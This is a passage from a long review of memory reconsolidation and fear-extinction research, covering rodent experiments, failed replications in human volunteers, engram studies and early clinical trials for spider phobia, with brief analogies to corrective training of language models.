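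Strong memories and old ones tend to resist disruption, but there are ways around both obstacles, at least in rodents. In *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, rats received ten pairings of tone and shock, enough to make the fear resistant, and then eight days of extinction. The experimenters next played the tone in a different chamber, where the fear came back, and injected the sedative midazolam straight afterwards. After the extinction and the return of fear, the drug could disrupt the strong memory.

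Novelty may help extinction weaken old fear memories. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* used mice that had learned a fear 30 days earlier. Nine of them spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena two hours before a reminder and extinction, and their fear did not return with time. The same procedure also prevented renewal and reinstatement.

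These conditions are plausible, and the latent-cause theory predicts several of them, but they make the reconsolidation hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever a treatment fails, a defender can say that the memory never destabilised because it was too strong or the reminder was not surprising enough.

### Extinction after a reminder

Drugs that block protein synthesis are toxic, and they remove a memory without the animal learning anything in its place. Extinction after a reminder is a closer parallel to corrective training because the animal learns from it.

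Monfils, Cowansage and colleagues first presented the method in a 2008 conference abstract, *Behavioral blockade of reconsolidation prevents return of fear*, and published the full paper in *Science* the following year. They paired a tone with a shock three times for each rat. A day later, every rat heard 19 tones without shocks, and the groups differed only in the gap between the first tone and the other 18. The gap was 10 minutes, one hour, six hours or 24 hours in four of the groups, and the fifth had no extra gap.

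A month later, fear had returned in the rats with no gap and in those with a gap of six or 24 hours, but not in those with a gap of 10 minutes or one hour. This upper limit on the gap fits the anisomycin experiments, where a six-hour delay also abolished the effect. The one-hour gap also prevented renewal, as well as reinstatement after five shocks.

*Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries* (Schaeffer, 2021), a summary of the *Science* paper of the same title, describes two further tests in which the experimenters paired the tone and shock again. After one new pairing, less fear returned in the one-hour group than in the rats whose extinction had no gap. In the other test, which used five new pairings, the one-hour group learned the fear less readily than even rats that had never been conditioned.

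A relearning test needs this comparison, and the result is stronger than rewriting requires. If the treatment had only deleted the old fear, the rats should have relearned it as fast as naive rats learn it. They learned more slowly, which suggests that they had kept some other learning, presumably that the tone was safe. But every rat given extinction training had heard the same 19 harmless tones, and those that heard them without the gap relearned faster. So either the gap changed the old fear or it made the safety learning unusually durable, and slow relearning alone doesn't show which.

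Other laboratories replicated the basic finding. Gershman and colleagues could cite eight successful rodent studies by 2017, and *Learned together, extinguished apart* found that the method prevented spontaneous recovery when the cue was a light. Schiller and colleagues tested the method in human volunteers in 2010. Some attempts failed, and some of the successes fit the reconsolidation account poorly.

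*Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* found that, in adolescent rats, a reminder reduced the return of fear even when it came after the extinction session. A reminder given that late cannot have made the memory modifiable during the session. The first tone of the session might have done so, but then extinction without a reminder should work just as well, since it begins with the same tone.

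*The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* tested whether the reminder has to be surprising. In its first experiment, the expected benefit failed to appear even in rats that had received no active drug. In the second, some rats heard a reminder tone followed by the usual shock, and others heard the tone alone. Both kinds of reminder made the rats slower to regain the fear later. This result fits poorly with the standard account, in which an unsurprising reminder should not open the memory to change.

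The timing is also odd. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* reports that 3.25 hours after extinction, rats given ordinary extinction showed little fear, while rats given retrieval-extinction behaved as though they had never had extinction, so their fear memory was still working. Defenders of reconsolidation can reply that restabilisation takes hours and that the rats in the anisomycin experiment were also still afraid four hours later. That is a fair reply, but a drug that stops the cell from rebuilding a memory need not follow the same timetable as training that changes what the cell rebuilds.

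The most damaging result for the method came from Luyten and Beckers at the University of Leuven, who published *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect* in 2017. They preregistered the study, fixing the procedure and analysis in public before collecting data. They repeated three of the main experiments by Monfils and colleagues as closely as they could and found no evidence that the reminder reduced the return of fear. Their rats behaved much like the original ones after ordinary extinction, so the difference between the laboratories' results lay in the rats given the reminder before extinction.

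### Failed replications with drugs

The drug effect seemed more reliable. When the Leuven group began looking for it, they knew of no published failure to produce it with tone fear in rodents under standard conditions, and most published effects were large. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) tried to produce the effect so that they could study how it works, but they never found it.

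In seven preregistered experiments, researchers trained rats with one or three pairings of a tone and a shock. A day later, they played the tone once in a different chamber as a reminder, and injected the rats with one of four drugs around the same time. Three of the drugs block protein synthesis, and the fourth, propranolol, is a heart medicine that some clinicians have tried on fearful patients. The rats heard the tone again at least a day later.

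The table gives the difference in freezing between drugged and control rats in standard deviations, calculated from the t statistics that Luyten and colleagues report. A negative number means that the drugged rats froze less, as reconsolidation theory predicts. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the drug does nothing than if it weakens the memory.

| Drug | Rats with drug / without | Difference in freezing | Bayes factor for no effect |
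|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol, experiment 1 | 8 / 8 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Propranolol, experiment 2 | 8 / 8 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| Propranolol, experiment 3 | 8 / 6 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| Propranolol, experiment 4 | 5 / 7 | −0.45 | 1.1 |
| Rapamycin, lower dose | 8 / 8 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Rapamycin, higher dose | 8 / 8 | 0.26 | 3.1 |
| Anisomycin | 10 / 12 | −0.21 | 1.8 |
| Cycloheximide | 14 / 12 | 0.41 | 4.8 |

No single experiment in the table is decisive. With eight rats in each group, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers considered their samples sufficient because published effects were often that large, but any one of these experiments could easily have missed a real effect half that size. The combined evidence is stronger, with a Bayes factor of 9.9 in favour of no effect.

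The failures are stronger evidence if the drugs were working. The protein blockers slowed the rats' weight gain for days. Cycloheximide also made rats forget an extinction session, so it could interfere with at least one kind of memory. But cycloheximide given straight after fear training should have stopped the fear from consolidating, and the rats froze more the next day instead of less. If the drug could not block a fear memory when it first formed, its failure to block one after a reminder is less surprising. Luyten and colleagues give the extinction result too much weight, given the failure to block consolidation.

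All of these injections went into the body, whereas Nader and colleagues infused anisomycin directly into the amygdala. One Leuven experiment copied their behavioural procedure exactly but not the infusion, and Luyten and colleagues accept that a local infusion might have worked. Their results therefore don't refute the 2000 experiment, but they count against a good deal of later work that relied on injections into the body, including a propranolol study whose procedure they repeated exactly.

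There may have been more failures than were published. Several researchers told the group privately that they had also failed to find the effect, and unpublished dissertations reported the same. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, studied fear of a place instead of a tone and reported evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. Publication bias makes an effect look larger than it is, but the effect may still be real.

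Proponents' reply predates both Leuven papers. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* argues that the reminder must destabilise the memory, and that mixed results may come from experiments in which it did not. Luyten and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude this, but point out that their rats clearly remembered the tone, that the missing shock should have surprised them, and that the memories were neither old nor especially strong. One remaining difference is that the rats came from another supplier. If the effect depends on such a small difference, it will be of little use outside the laboratories that find it.

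The reply would be more convincing if researchers measured destabilisation separately from the treatment's result. Otherwise, "the memory did not destabilise" only restates that the treatment failed. Based on the synaptic work, a laboratory that fails to find the effect could check whether its reminder triggers receptor exchange and protein breakdown. If both occur and the drug still does nothing, that would seriously weaken the hypothesis.

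### Looking for the memory in labelled cells

Freezing shows whether a rat expresses a fear, and in every test so far researchers have had to infer from it what the rat still stores. A physical marker of the memory would allow a more direct check. Neuroscientists call the lasting trace of an experience an engram, and since the 2000s they have been able to label some of the cells in one.

The method relies on genes that switch on when a neuron is very active. Researchers engineer mice so that these genes also trigger a label during a chosen period, such as fear training. The label can include a protein that lets researchers turn the same cells on or off later. It is an imperfect marker of activity because not all neuronal activity switches on the genes, and studies conflict on which firing patterns do (Zaki and Cai, 2024, *Memory engram stability and flexibility*).

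Ryan and colleagues used this method in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015). They labelled cells in the hippocampus, a region needed for memories of places, while mice learned to fear a chamber, and then gave the mice anisomycin. The mice later showed little fear in the chamber, which by the usual standard meant the memory was gone. But the mice froze in a different chamber when the experimenters used light to switch on the labelled cells. The drug had prevented the synapses on these cells from strengthening, yet the cells had kept their pattern of connections with one another. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that retrieving it requires strong synapses.

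This undermines the inference that an animal that has lost its fear has also lost the memory, and much of the evidence for reconsolidation relies on that inference. If anisomycin after training leaves a memory stored but impossible to retrieve with natural cues, anisomycin after a reminder may do the same. Fear could then fail to return even in the tests designed to bring it back, because waiting, a change of chamber and a reminder shock all depend on natural cues to retrieve the memory. The memory would be like the learning in the network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed, which is cut off from the network's output. This would not be rewriting, because the memory is still stored, and it would not quite be an overlay, because no new learning covers the memory.

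Direct stimulation is limited as evidence because forcing a group of cells to fire together may produce a response that no natural event could produce again. A memory that only a laser can reactivate poses little practical risk. The standard has to be stricter for a language model, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them.

Ordinary extinction also appears to leave the original fear cells in place. In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory* (2019), Lacagnina and colleagues labelled hippocampal cells that were active during fear training in some mice and during extinction in others. Extinction suppressed the fear cells and activated a second group. Silencing the extinction cells made the fear return, and stimulating them reduced it. Silencing the fear cells weakened spontaneous recovery, so those cells were still helping to produce the relapse.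 This is a clear case of overlay, in which two sets of cells compete to control the same behaviour.

Khalaf and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Reactivation of recall-induced neurons contributes to remote fear memory attenuation* (2018). They labelled hippocampal cells that were active when mice recalled a month-old fear. Many of the same cells became active again as extinction succeeded, and the fear fell less when the researchers suppressed these cells during extinction. They argued that a successful treatment updates the original memory trace toward safety instead of only forming a competing one.

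Bellfy and Kwapis describe similar evidence from their own laboratory, using a memory that involves no fear. Mice learned the locations of two identical objects, and a day later they found that one had been moved. The neurons active in the second session overlapped strongly with those that had held the original memory. Anisomycin given after that session impaired memory for both the old and the new locations, so the mice had apparently revised the existing memory rather than formed a separate one.

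The fear results can be reconciled. Lacagnina and colleagues labelled cells during the original learning, while Khalaf and colleagues labelled them during recall a month later, and these may be different cells. More importantly, showing that a cell must be active during extinction does not show that extinction changed it. The old cells may have to fire because they signal that the feared situation is back, while what the animal learns during extinction may be stored elsewhere.

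The network with two weights behaves this way because half of its correction went to the weight on the cue. Khalaf and colleagues' finding therefore supports the claim that a correction needs reactivation to work, but it is much weaker evidence that the correction rewrites the reactivated memory. An experimenter would have to show that by switching the original fear cells back on after a successful treatment and finding that the animal was no longer afraid.

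## Experiments on human volunteers and the attempts to repeat them

In 2009 and 2010, two research groups reported that reminding people of a learned fear could make the fear changeable, as earlier experiments had suggested in rats. One group combined the reminder with the drug propranolol, and the other followed it with extinction. Many attempts to repeat these results have failed, including some by one of the original laboratories, and researchers disagree about whether the failures count against the theory.

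### Extinction ten minutes after a reminder

Schiller, Monfils and colleagues published the extinction experiment in *Nature* in 2010. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. On the first day, volunteers saw coloured squares on a screen, and one colour sometimes came with a shock to the wrist. The experimenters measured fear by skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. On the second day, all the volunteers had extinction. One group saw the shock colour once, without a shock, as a reminder 10 minutes before extinction began. Another group had the reminder six hours before, and the rest had none.

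A day later, the fear had returned in the six-hour group and the no-reminder group but not in the 10-minute group. This matched the timing in rats. The analysis covered 65 people, with 42 in the 10-minute and no-reminder groups combined and 23 in the six-hour group.

In another experiment, volunteers learned to fear squares of two colours and were then reminded of only one. On the last day, the experimenters tried to bring the fear back by giving them shocks without showing any squares. The volunteers then reacted less to the colour they had been reminded of than to the other one. If the reminder had only made people calmer, it should have reduced their fear of both colours. *Are fear memories erasable?* (Golkar, Bellander and colleagues, 2012) reports that the benefit of the 10-minute gap was still there a year later, when Schiller's group again tried to bring the fear back with shocks.

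The method attracted a lot of attention from clinicians because it needs no drug and adds only a short wait to ordinary extinction.

### Propranolol and the startle response

The drugs that block protein synthesis in rats are not safe for volunteers, so Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet used propranolol in their 2009 experiment. Propranolol blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, and researchers think it affects protein synthesis indirectly. Kindt's group measured fear by the startle response, using electrodes near the eye to record how hard each volunteer blinked at a burst of noise. People blink harder when they are afraid.

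*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt, 2017) summarises what Kindt's laboratory found in this and later experiments. Volunteers who took propranolol around the time of a reminder no longer startled more at the feared picture the next day, and shocks did not bring the fear back. In one experiment the effect lasted at least a month. Propranolol without a reminder did not reduce the fear.

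The volunteers still rated a shock as likely when they saw the picture, and Thome, Koppe and colleagues (2016) note in *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* that propranolol did not change their skin conductance either. The treatment had therefore removed one response but left other effects of the same learning in place.

The two original findings therefore support each other less than they seem to. Schiller's group found its effect in skin conductance, which propranolol does not affect. When Soeter and Kindt tried both treatments in the same design in 2011, propranolol prevented the startle response from returning, but extinction after a reminder did not. One possible explanation is that the two measures reflect different memories. Startle depends on the amygdala, while skin conductance mostly tracks what a person consciously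 expects.

The timing of the drug raised another doubt. Volunteers in the 2009 experiment took propranolol before the reminder, so it may have interfered with recalling the fear instead of with storing it again. Kindt's laboratory later found the same effect when volunteers took the drug just after the reminder, which largely answers this objection.

### Surprising and unsurprising reminders

Kindt's laboratory also produced the best evidence in people that a reminder has to be surprising. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments by Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt that varied how surprising the reminder was.

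In the 2013 experiment, some volunteers saw a picture three times and received a shock every time. Others received a shock only one of the three times. The next day, both groups saw the picture once more, with a shock, and took propranolol. The drug reduced fear only in the second group, for whom the shock was a surprise. Both groups went through the same events on the second day, so the difference must have come from what they had learned to expect.

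The 2014 experiment tested whether there can be too much surprise. Volunteers learned that a shock followed every second presentation of a picture, but never the first. The next day, they saw the picture one, two or four times without a shock and then took propranolol. Seeing it once was no surprise, because they didn't expect a shock the first time. Those who saw it twice were surprised once, when no shock followed the second presentation, and those who saw it four times were surprised more than once. Propranolol strongly reduced the fear after two presentations but not after one or four.

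Four presentations did not extinguish the fear either. Researchers call this state "limbo", since the memory seems to be neither open to disruption nor overlaid by new safety learning. The pattern fits the prediction of Gershman and colleagues that an old memory changes most at an intermediate level of surprise. If one extra presentation produces a strong effect where there was none, and two more abolish it, a therapist would have to know a patient's learning history in detail to choose the right number.

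### The first attempts to repeat the extinction result

Kindt and Soeter tried extinction after a reminder in two studies with pictures of spiders, and the fear returned in both. Oyarzún and colleagues then reported what they believed was the first successful replication. They replaced the shock with two unpleasant sounds, a girl screaming and a pig squealing, and paired each sound with its own coloured square. They recruited 21 people and dropped four who had not learned or lost the fear properly.

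On the second day, the remaining 17 saw one of the two squares as a reminder, watched television for ten minutes and then had extinction training with both squares. On the third day, they heard the sounds again without the squares. In the next test, they reacted more to the square that had not served as the reminder. The difference was large (0.83 standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics), but Golkar and colleagues point out that it was confined to the first trial of the test. Oyarzún and colleagues themselves thought the method too fragile for clinical use.

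Golkar and colleagues ran two similar experiments, and neither found a benefit. They tested 19 people with pictures of fearful faces and 20 with coloured squares, and gave shocks on half the trials. In the experiment with squares, which was closer to Schiller's, skin conductance rose after the reminder shocks for both feared colours, with no significant difference between them. Excluding volunteers who had learned or extinguished poorly did not change the results.

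These experiments were too small to be conclusive. An experiment in which 20 people each serve as their own comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Golkar and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Small experiments are also more likely to overestimate the effects they do find, so the large difference Oyarzún found may be inflated.

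### A registered replication and a reanalysis

Chalkia, Beckers and colleagues at KU Leuven planned a much larger test. Beckers had also worked on the failed replication in rats. McIntosh and Chambers (2020), editors at *Cortex*, which published the study, describe the project in *The three R's of scientific integrity*. The journal accepted the plan in February 2017 and promised to publish the result whatever it was. The team would repeat Schiller's main experiment with the 10-minute and no-reminder groups, using 124 people instead of the original 42. This gave them at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

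They ran into trouble within a month. Researchers in this field usually drop volunteers who never learn the fear or never lose it, because neither group can show a return of fear. The *Nature* paper reported dropping 8% of its volunteers. When Chalkia's team applied the same published rules to their first 35 volunteers, about three-quarters failed. A 2012 paper by Schiller's group gave slightly different rules, which Schiller said were the accurate ones, but they would have excluded a similar share.

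The team stopped testing and asked for the original data, which arrived five months later. Schiller explained that the six exclusions reported in the *Nature* paper were only the people who had completed all three days. The researchers had dropped about half of everyone who enrolled, based on "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available". Since 65 people remained in the analysis, this suggests that roughly 65 were excluded, rather than six.

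Such judgement calls can unintentionally create a difference between groups. The groups had already received different treatments by the end of the second day, so the treatment could have partly influenced who was kept.

Schiller and the senior author, Phelps, tried to write down the rules they had followed. Their best list had 11 conditions and matched 93% of the original decisions. Chalkia's team used this list and had to test 246 people to reach the planned 124, finishing in February 2020. Fear returned in both groups, and the reminder did not reduce it.

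Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers also reanalysed the 2010 data, repeating the key analyses of the main experiment with the exclusion rules from the *Nature* paper, with the rules from a later correction, with no exclusions, and with the original judgement calls about whom to exclude. Only the analysis using the judgement calls produced a pattern resembling the published one, and even then the difference between the groups in the return of fear was not statistically significant.

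To show that the reminder helped, the researchers needed a significant difference between the groups. A significant rise in fear in one group but not the other is not enough, because the two rises may be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

In the experiment with two feared colours, the team could not examine the effect of exclusions because some data were missing. When they analysed the data they had, they could not reproduce the statistical result the conclusion depended on.

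McIntosh and Chambers credit the original researchers for sharing their data and publishing a correction in *Nature* in 2018, but conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people. This seems right, and it also applies to the one-year follow-up, which came from the same study. Their conclusion does not discredit other laboratories' positive results, but it does discount the finding that led many of them to look for the effect. McIntosh and Chambers also learned of several attempts that researchers had abandoned because they had to exclude so many volunteers.

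### Attempts to repeat the propranolol result

By 2017, Kindt's laboratory had reported at least 11 successful propranolol experiments and one failure. Thome and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt by an independent group. They taught 80 women that pictures of a spider and a snake usually came with a shock, while a picture of a mug was safe. The next day, each woman saw one of the two animals as a reminder. Each woman then took propranolol or a placebo, listened to neutral information about the animal, or had 15 minutes of film trailers, recorded noises and massage.

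On the third day, the women who had taken propranolol and those on placebo startled equally at the animal from the reminder, so propranolol had not reduced that fear. The propranolol group did startle less at that animal than at the other one, which on its own would look like a successful replication, but the gap came from a stronger reaction to the other animal. After a few shocks, fear returned in every group.

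Propranolol normally lowers heart rate and blood pressure, but in Thome and colleagues' experiment it lowered neither significantly compared with the placebo. The drug may not have been fully active, in which case the experiment was a poor test of it.

Schroyens and colleagues worked with Kindt to test whether an unfamiliar setting would stop a reminder from working, using almost the same procedure as the laboratory's successful experiments. The feared pictures appeared with a living room or garden in the background. The background stayed the same during the reminder for 20 people and changed for 19. They expected propranolol to work only with the familiar background, but it did not work with either. Pilot experiments with another 51 people had also found no effect.

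Stemerding and colleagues, also in Kindt's laboratory, then repeated the 2014 experiment with one, two or four presentations in the reminder. They preregistered the study and tested 91 people, about 30 in each group, all of whom took propranolol. They replaced the pictures of a spider and a gun with coloured patterns, and changed the instructions to say that the shock would come on every other trial instead of on 50% of trials.

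The two-presentation group should have been the only one to lose its fear. After a few shocks on the third day, fear returned in all three groups, and the data were about 11 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. The test before the shocks was harder to interpret. No group reacted more to the shock pattern than to the safe one, mainly because reactions to the safe pattern had risen.

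Deng, Shi and colleagues (2020) report a more favourable result in *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear*. They used the unpleasant stimulus itself as the reminder, instead of the cue that predicted it, so their success does not show that the original procedure is reliable.

The failures from Kindt's own laboratory are the most informative of these results. An independent group may fail because it lacks some skill or detail that the original researchers take for granted, but this is unlikely when a laboratory repeats its own procedure. The laboratory's willingness to publish these failures also makes it less likely that its earlier successes appeared only because of selective reporting.

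### Different effects after 30 minutes and a day

Schiller also co-authored a more recent set of experiments that found a benefit. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how soon the benefit of a reminder appears. The benefit should take hours to appear if it depends on neurons making new protein. Their first experiment tested 57 people 30 minutes after extinction. Fear had already returned in those who had no reminder but not in those who had one.

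In the next experiment, 79 people learned to fear two colours and were reminded of only one before extinction. Separate groups took the test after 30 minutes, six hours or 24 hours. Neither fear had returned at 30 minutes, but both had at six hours. At 24 hours, only the fear of the colour without a reminder had returned, as reconsolidation theory predicts. The difference between the colours at 24 hours was about 0.8 standard deviations, close to the difference Oyarzún and colleagues found.

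Ni and colleagues attribute the long-term effect to reconsolidation and the short-term effect to a form of memory suppression, in which the brain keeps an unwanted memory from coming to mind. People who reported better control over intrusive thoughts showed less return of fear at 30 minutes. In a third experiment, with 75 people, the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain involved in such control, and the short-term effect disappeared.

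If this account is correct, an early test of a treatment can mislead. The volunteers who seemed free of fear after 30 minutes would have been suppressing a memory that was still intact, and the fear was back by six hours. Developers who test a corrected model only at the end of training could make a similar mistake.

*eLife* published reviewers' serious objections with a revised version of *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms*. One reviewer noticed that volunteers had dropped out unevenly across groups. In the first experiment, all eight people who stopped after the first day were in the no-reminder group, although the groups had not yet received different treatments. In the second, 19 of the 37 who stopped after the second day were in the 30-minute group and only five were in the six-hour group. This imbalance suggests that the researchers may not have assigned people to groups at random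 or run the groups at the same time.

The reviewers also questioned the measure. Ni and colleagues calculated the return of fear by subtracting the reaction to a safe colour from the reaction to a feared one. In the 30-minute group, reactions to the safe colour were unusually high, which made the return of fear look smaller. One reviewer said the 30-minute and six-hour groups otherwise looked the same.

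The experiments also conflict. Without a reminder, fear returned within 30 minutes in the first experiment but not in the second. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the short-term effect spreading from one colour to the other. A reviewer suggested that the second experiment may have failed to replicate the first.

Ni and colleagues report that their results hold when they include the volunteers they had set aside as non-learners, but that check does not address the high reactions to the safe colour at 30 minutes. This problem affects the 24-hour result less, because that result compares two feared colours in the same people, so the reaction to the safe colour cancels out. The 24-hour result is evidence for the effect, but it comes from 26 people.

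### The record as a whole

Kredlow, Unger and Otto published a meta-analysis of extinction after a reminder in 2016, and other researchers have pooled studies of other treatments. As Schroyens and colleagues explain, some features of the procedure seemed to go with success in these analyses. But such comparisons are only correlational, because studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others. Researchers doing a meta-analysis also take the published numbers as given. McIntosh and Chambers point out that the earlier meta-analyses had not uncovered the problems with the 2010 study, which emerged only when another team tried to follow its rules exactly.

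In their 2026 review of experiments on the return of fear with time, Anderson and colleagues conclude that only a minority of later studies have repeated the 2010 finding, citing two successes and seven failures. Counting studies slightly understates the support, because the two successes had 294 volunteers in total (219 and 75), compared with 452 in the seven failures. The larger success tested people up to three months after extinction.

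These totals are only a rough guide, since the studies used different procedures and Anderson and colleagues did not pool the results. Chalkia's experiment also deserves more weight than its size suggests. The journal had accepted the plan in advance, so the team could not choose an analysis after seeing the results, and the journal would have published the paper whatever the outcome.

An experiment with 124 people would almost certainly have found an effect as large and reliable as the first reports implied. There may still be a smaller effect, or one that appears only under certain conditions. For now, we should expect adding a reminder to extinction to usually make little difference in healthy volunteers.

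### Can a failed experiment count against the theory?

Defenders of reconsolidation respond to these failures as they do to the ones in rats, by arguing that the reminder may not have destabilised the memory. A volunteer's fearful reaction to the reminder does not prove that the memory was destabilised, because people can apparently recall a fear without destabilising it.

Experiments on people, like the animal work on synapses, give this reply some support. In the 2013 experiment, the same reminder had different effects depending on earlier learning. Anderson and colleagues also describe an experiment that used extinction instead of propranolol and found the same pattern as in 2014: presenting the cue twice beforehand reduced the return of fear, while presenting it once or four times did not. It is hard to see why a general calming effect or a placebo effect would be strongest after two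 presentations.

Defenders can also argue that the failed propranolol experiments were poor tests, because ordinary learning went wrong in them.

| Experiment | Fear learning on day 1 (startle) | Effect of extinction on day 3 | Reaction to the safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thome and colleagues | Clear | Startle fell no more for the feared pictures than for the safe one | Fear spread to it |
| Schroyens and colleagues | Weak | Little or none | Fear spread to it |
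| Stemerding and colleagues | Clear | Little or none | Rose by day 3 |

Extinction is one of the most reliable effects in fear research. If ten or twelve presentations without a shock did not produce it, the volunteers may have learned in an unusual way, or the measurements may have been too noisy to detect a subtler effect. Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what anyone can conclude from their experiment.

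Critics can reply that noisy measurements also produce false successes, especially in small groups. Poor learning also doesn't fully explain the failures. When Schroyens and colleagues looked only at the 11 people who had learned the fear well, they saw no sign that propranolol had worked, although 11 people are too few to be sure.

The explanations for the failures also tend to contradict one another. Schroyens and colleagues consider whether their volunteers had learned the fear too weakly for a reminder to destabilise it. Stemerding and colleagues suggest that theirs may have learned it too strongly. They also suggest that their clearer instructions backfired, because people who knew the exact rule may have taken a violation of it as a sign that a new situation had begun. Each explanation is plausible, but if both weak and strong learning can explain a failure, the theory needs to specify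 in advance how strong the learning should be.

Golkar and colleagues examined one such explanation. Oyarzún and colleagues had argued that Kindt and Soeter failed because they gave shocks on most trials, which made the fear too strong to change. But Kindt and Soeter had used as few as four pairings of picture and shock, fewer than the successful studies, and a group led by Ågren had reported success with 16 pairings and a shock every time. Frequent shocks should also make a missing shock more surprising, which ought to make the fear easier to change.

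The same problem arises with the setting in which the reminder is given. Some experiments suggest that an unfamiliar setting prevents an old memory from changing, because the learner forms a new memory instead. Others suggest that strong or old memories change only in an unfamiliar setting. Both could be true, but then researchers can explain almost any result by deciding afterwards how strong the memory was.

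These arguments would be easier to settle if researchers could observe destabilisation in people. At present, they can only infer it from a loss of fear the next day, so a failed treatment cannot count against the theory.

The closest thing to an independent sign that a reminder worked is a fall in how strongly people expect a shock, which suggests that the reminder surprised them. In Stemerding and colleagues' experiment, expectations did not fall on average in the group that should have been surprised, which fits the view that the reminder failed. But 13 of the 31 people in that group did lower their expectations, and they lost no more fear than the other 18. Stemerding and colleagues conclude that surprise is not enough, and that either the conditions for reconsolidation are more complicated than researchers believed or something else caused the earlier successes. *Verbal manipulations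 of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* reports that instructions meant to change what volunteers expected to learn also made no difference.

The failed replications refute the narrower claim that the published procedures reliably weaken fear, because repeating a procedure tests that claim even if nobody can observe whether the memory destabilised. They leave open whether human memories ever destabilise. The narrower claim matters more for corrective training, because developers can't rely on a method that works only under unknown conditions. It is also harder to excuse a failed experiment on a language model by saying the right conditions weren't met, because experimenters can check whether the model is misbehaving when they apply the correction.

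The most decisive evidence in people would come from a marker of destabilisation, perhaps in brain activity, that researchers could measure straight after the reminder. They could use it to predict whose fear would return and publish the predictions before the final test. If fear returned as often in people with the marker as in people without it, in an experiment where ordinary extinction worked, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

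Until someone finds a marker, the best available test is probably to try to reproduce the 2014 pattern. Several laboratories could give large groups one, two or four shock-free presentations, with propranolol for half of each group and a placebo for the other half, and fix the rules for excluding volunteers before they begin. According to the theory, propranolol should help only after two presentations. If that pattern appeared across laboratories, small differences in procedure would become a credible explanation for the past failures. If it did not, defenders of the theory would lose their best evidence that the right amount of surprise makes a human memory open to change.

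## Clinical trials and therapists' case reports

Patients' fears are harder to study than those volunteers learn in a laboratory, because they are often years old and nobody knows exactly how they were learned. The evidence that reactivation helps patients comes from randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, and from therapists' reports on individual cases. The comparison each makes determines what it can show about memory.

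| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The same patient before and after treatment | The patient improved, for any of several reasons |
| Drug and placebo, both with a reminder | The drug added something |
| Drug with a reminder and drug without one | The drug needed the reminder |
| Two treatments that worked equally well at first, after an attempt to bring the symptom back | One treatment left less of the old learning, or stronger new learning |

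A case report compares a patient only with the same patient at an earlier time. Most of the trials compare a drug with a placebo. None of the trials described here included an attempt to bring a symptom back, as experiments with rats do, because that could harm the patient.

### Phobia

The most impressive result comes from Kindt's laboratory, which had also run the first propranolol experiments on volunteers. *An abrupt transformation of phobic behavior after a post-retrieval amnesic agent* (Soeter and Kindt, 2015) studied 45 people who were afraid of spiders. Fifteen spent two minutes near a tarantula and then took propranolol, 15 had the same exposure and then took a placebo, and 15 took propranolol without seeing the tarantula.

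Only the people who were both exposed to the tarantula and given the drug improved. Many could touch or even hold a spider, and the change lasted at least a year. At first they still said they were afraid of spiders, and their fear ratings fell only months later. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* adds that the improvement extended beyond the tarantula to other reminders of spiders.

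This trial's third group makes it better evidence for reconsolidation than most later trials. Neither the drug alone nor a brief exposure alone can explain the result. But the groups were small, and participants did not need a diagnosable phobia to take part.

*Placebo and Non-specific Effects in Reconsolidation-Based Treatment for Arachnophobia* (Elsey and Kindt, 2021) tested the method on people who had a spider phobia and wanted treatment. In the first experiment, 43 patients each had one of four kinds of encounter with a tarantula and then took propranolol. In one version, the clinician told patients they would have to touch the tarantula, then told them at the last moment that they didn't have to. In another, patients stood barefoot in an enclosure and brushed a smaller, faster tarantula with a paintbrush.

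About a week later, the patients' distress near a spider had fallen by 19 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the version. In each group, between half and three-quarters of the patients could touch the tarantula. A therapist with 43 such cases might reasonably have concluded that the treatment worked by changing the memory.

Elsey and Kindt then gave 26 more patients the first version, followed by either propranolol or a placebo, and found no evidence that the drug helped. Thirteen people per group are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but they should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the almost all-or-nothing one in 2015. Much of the improvement in the first experiment therefore probably came from the encounter itself and from patients' expectations.

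Trials of other fears have also been disappointing. Kindt's group found that propranolol did not reliably reduce fear of public speaking more than a placebo did. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (2022) gave patients the drug around the time of dental surgery and found no significant benefit during the operation or for dental anxiety in general.

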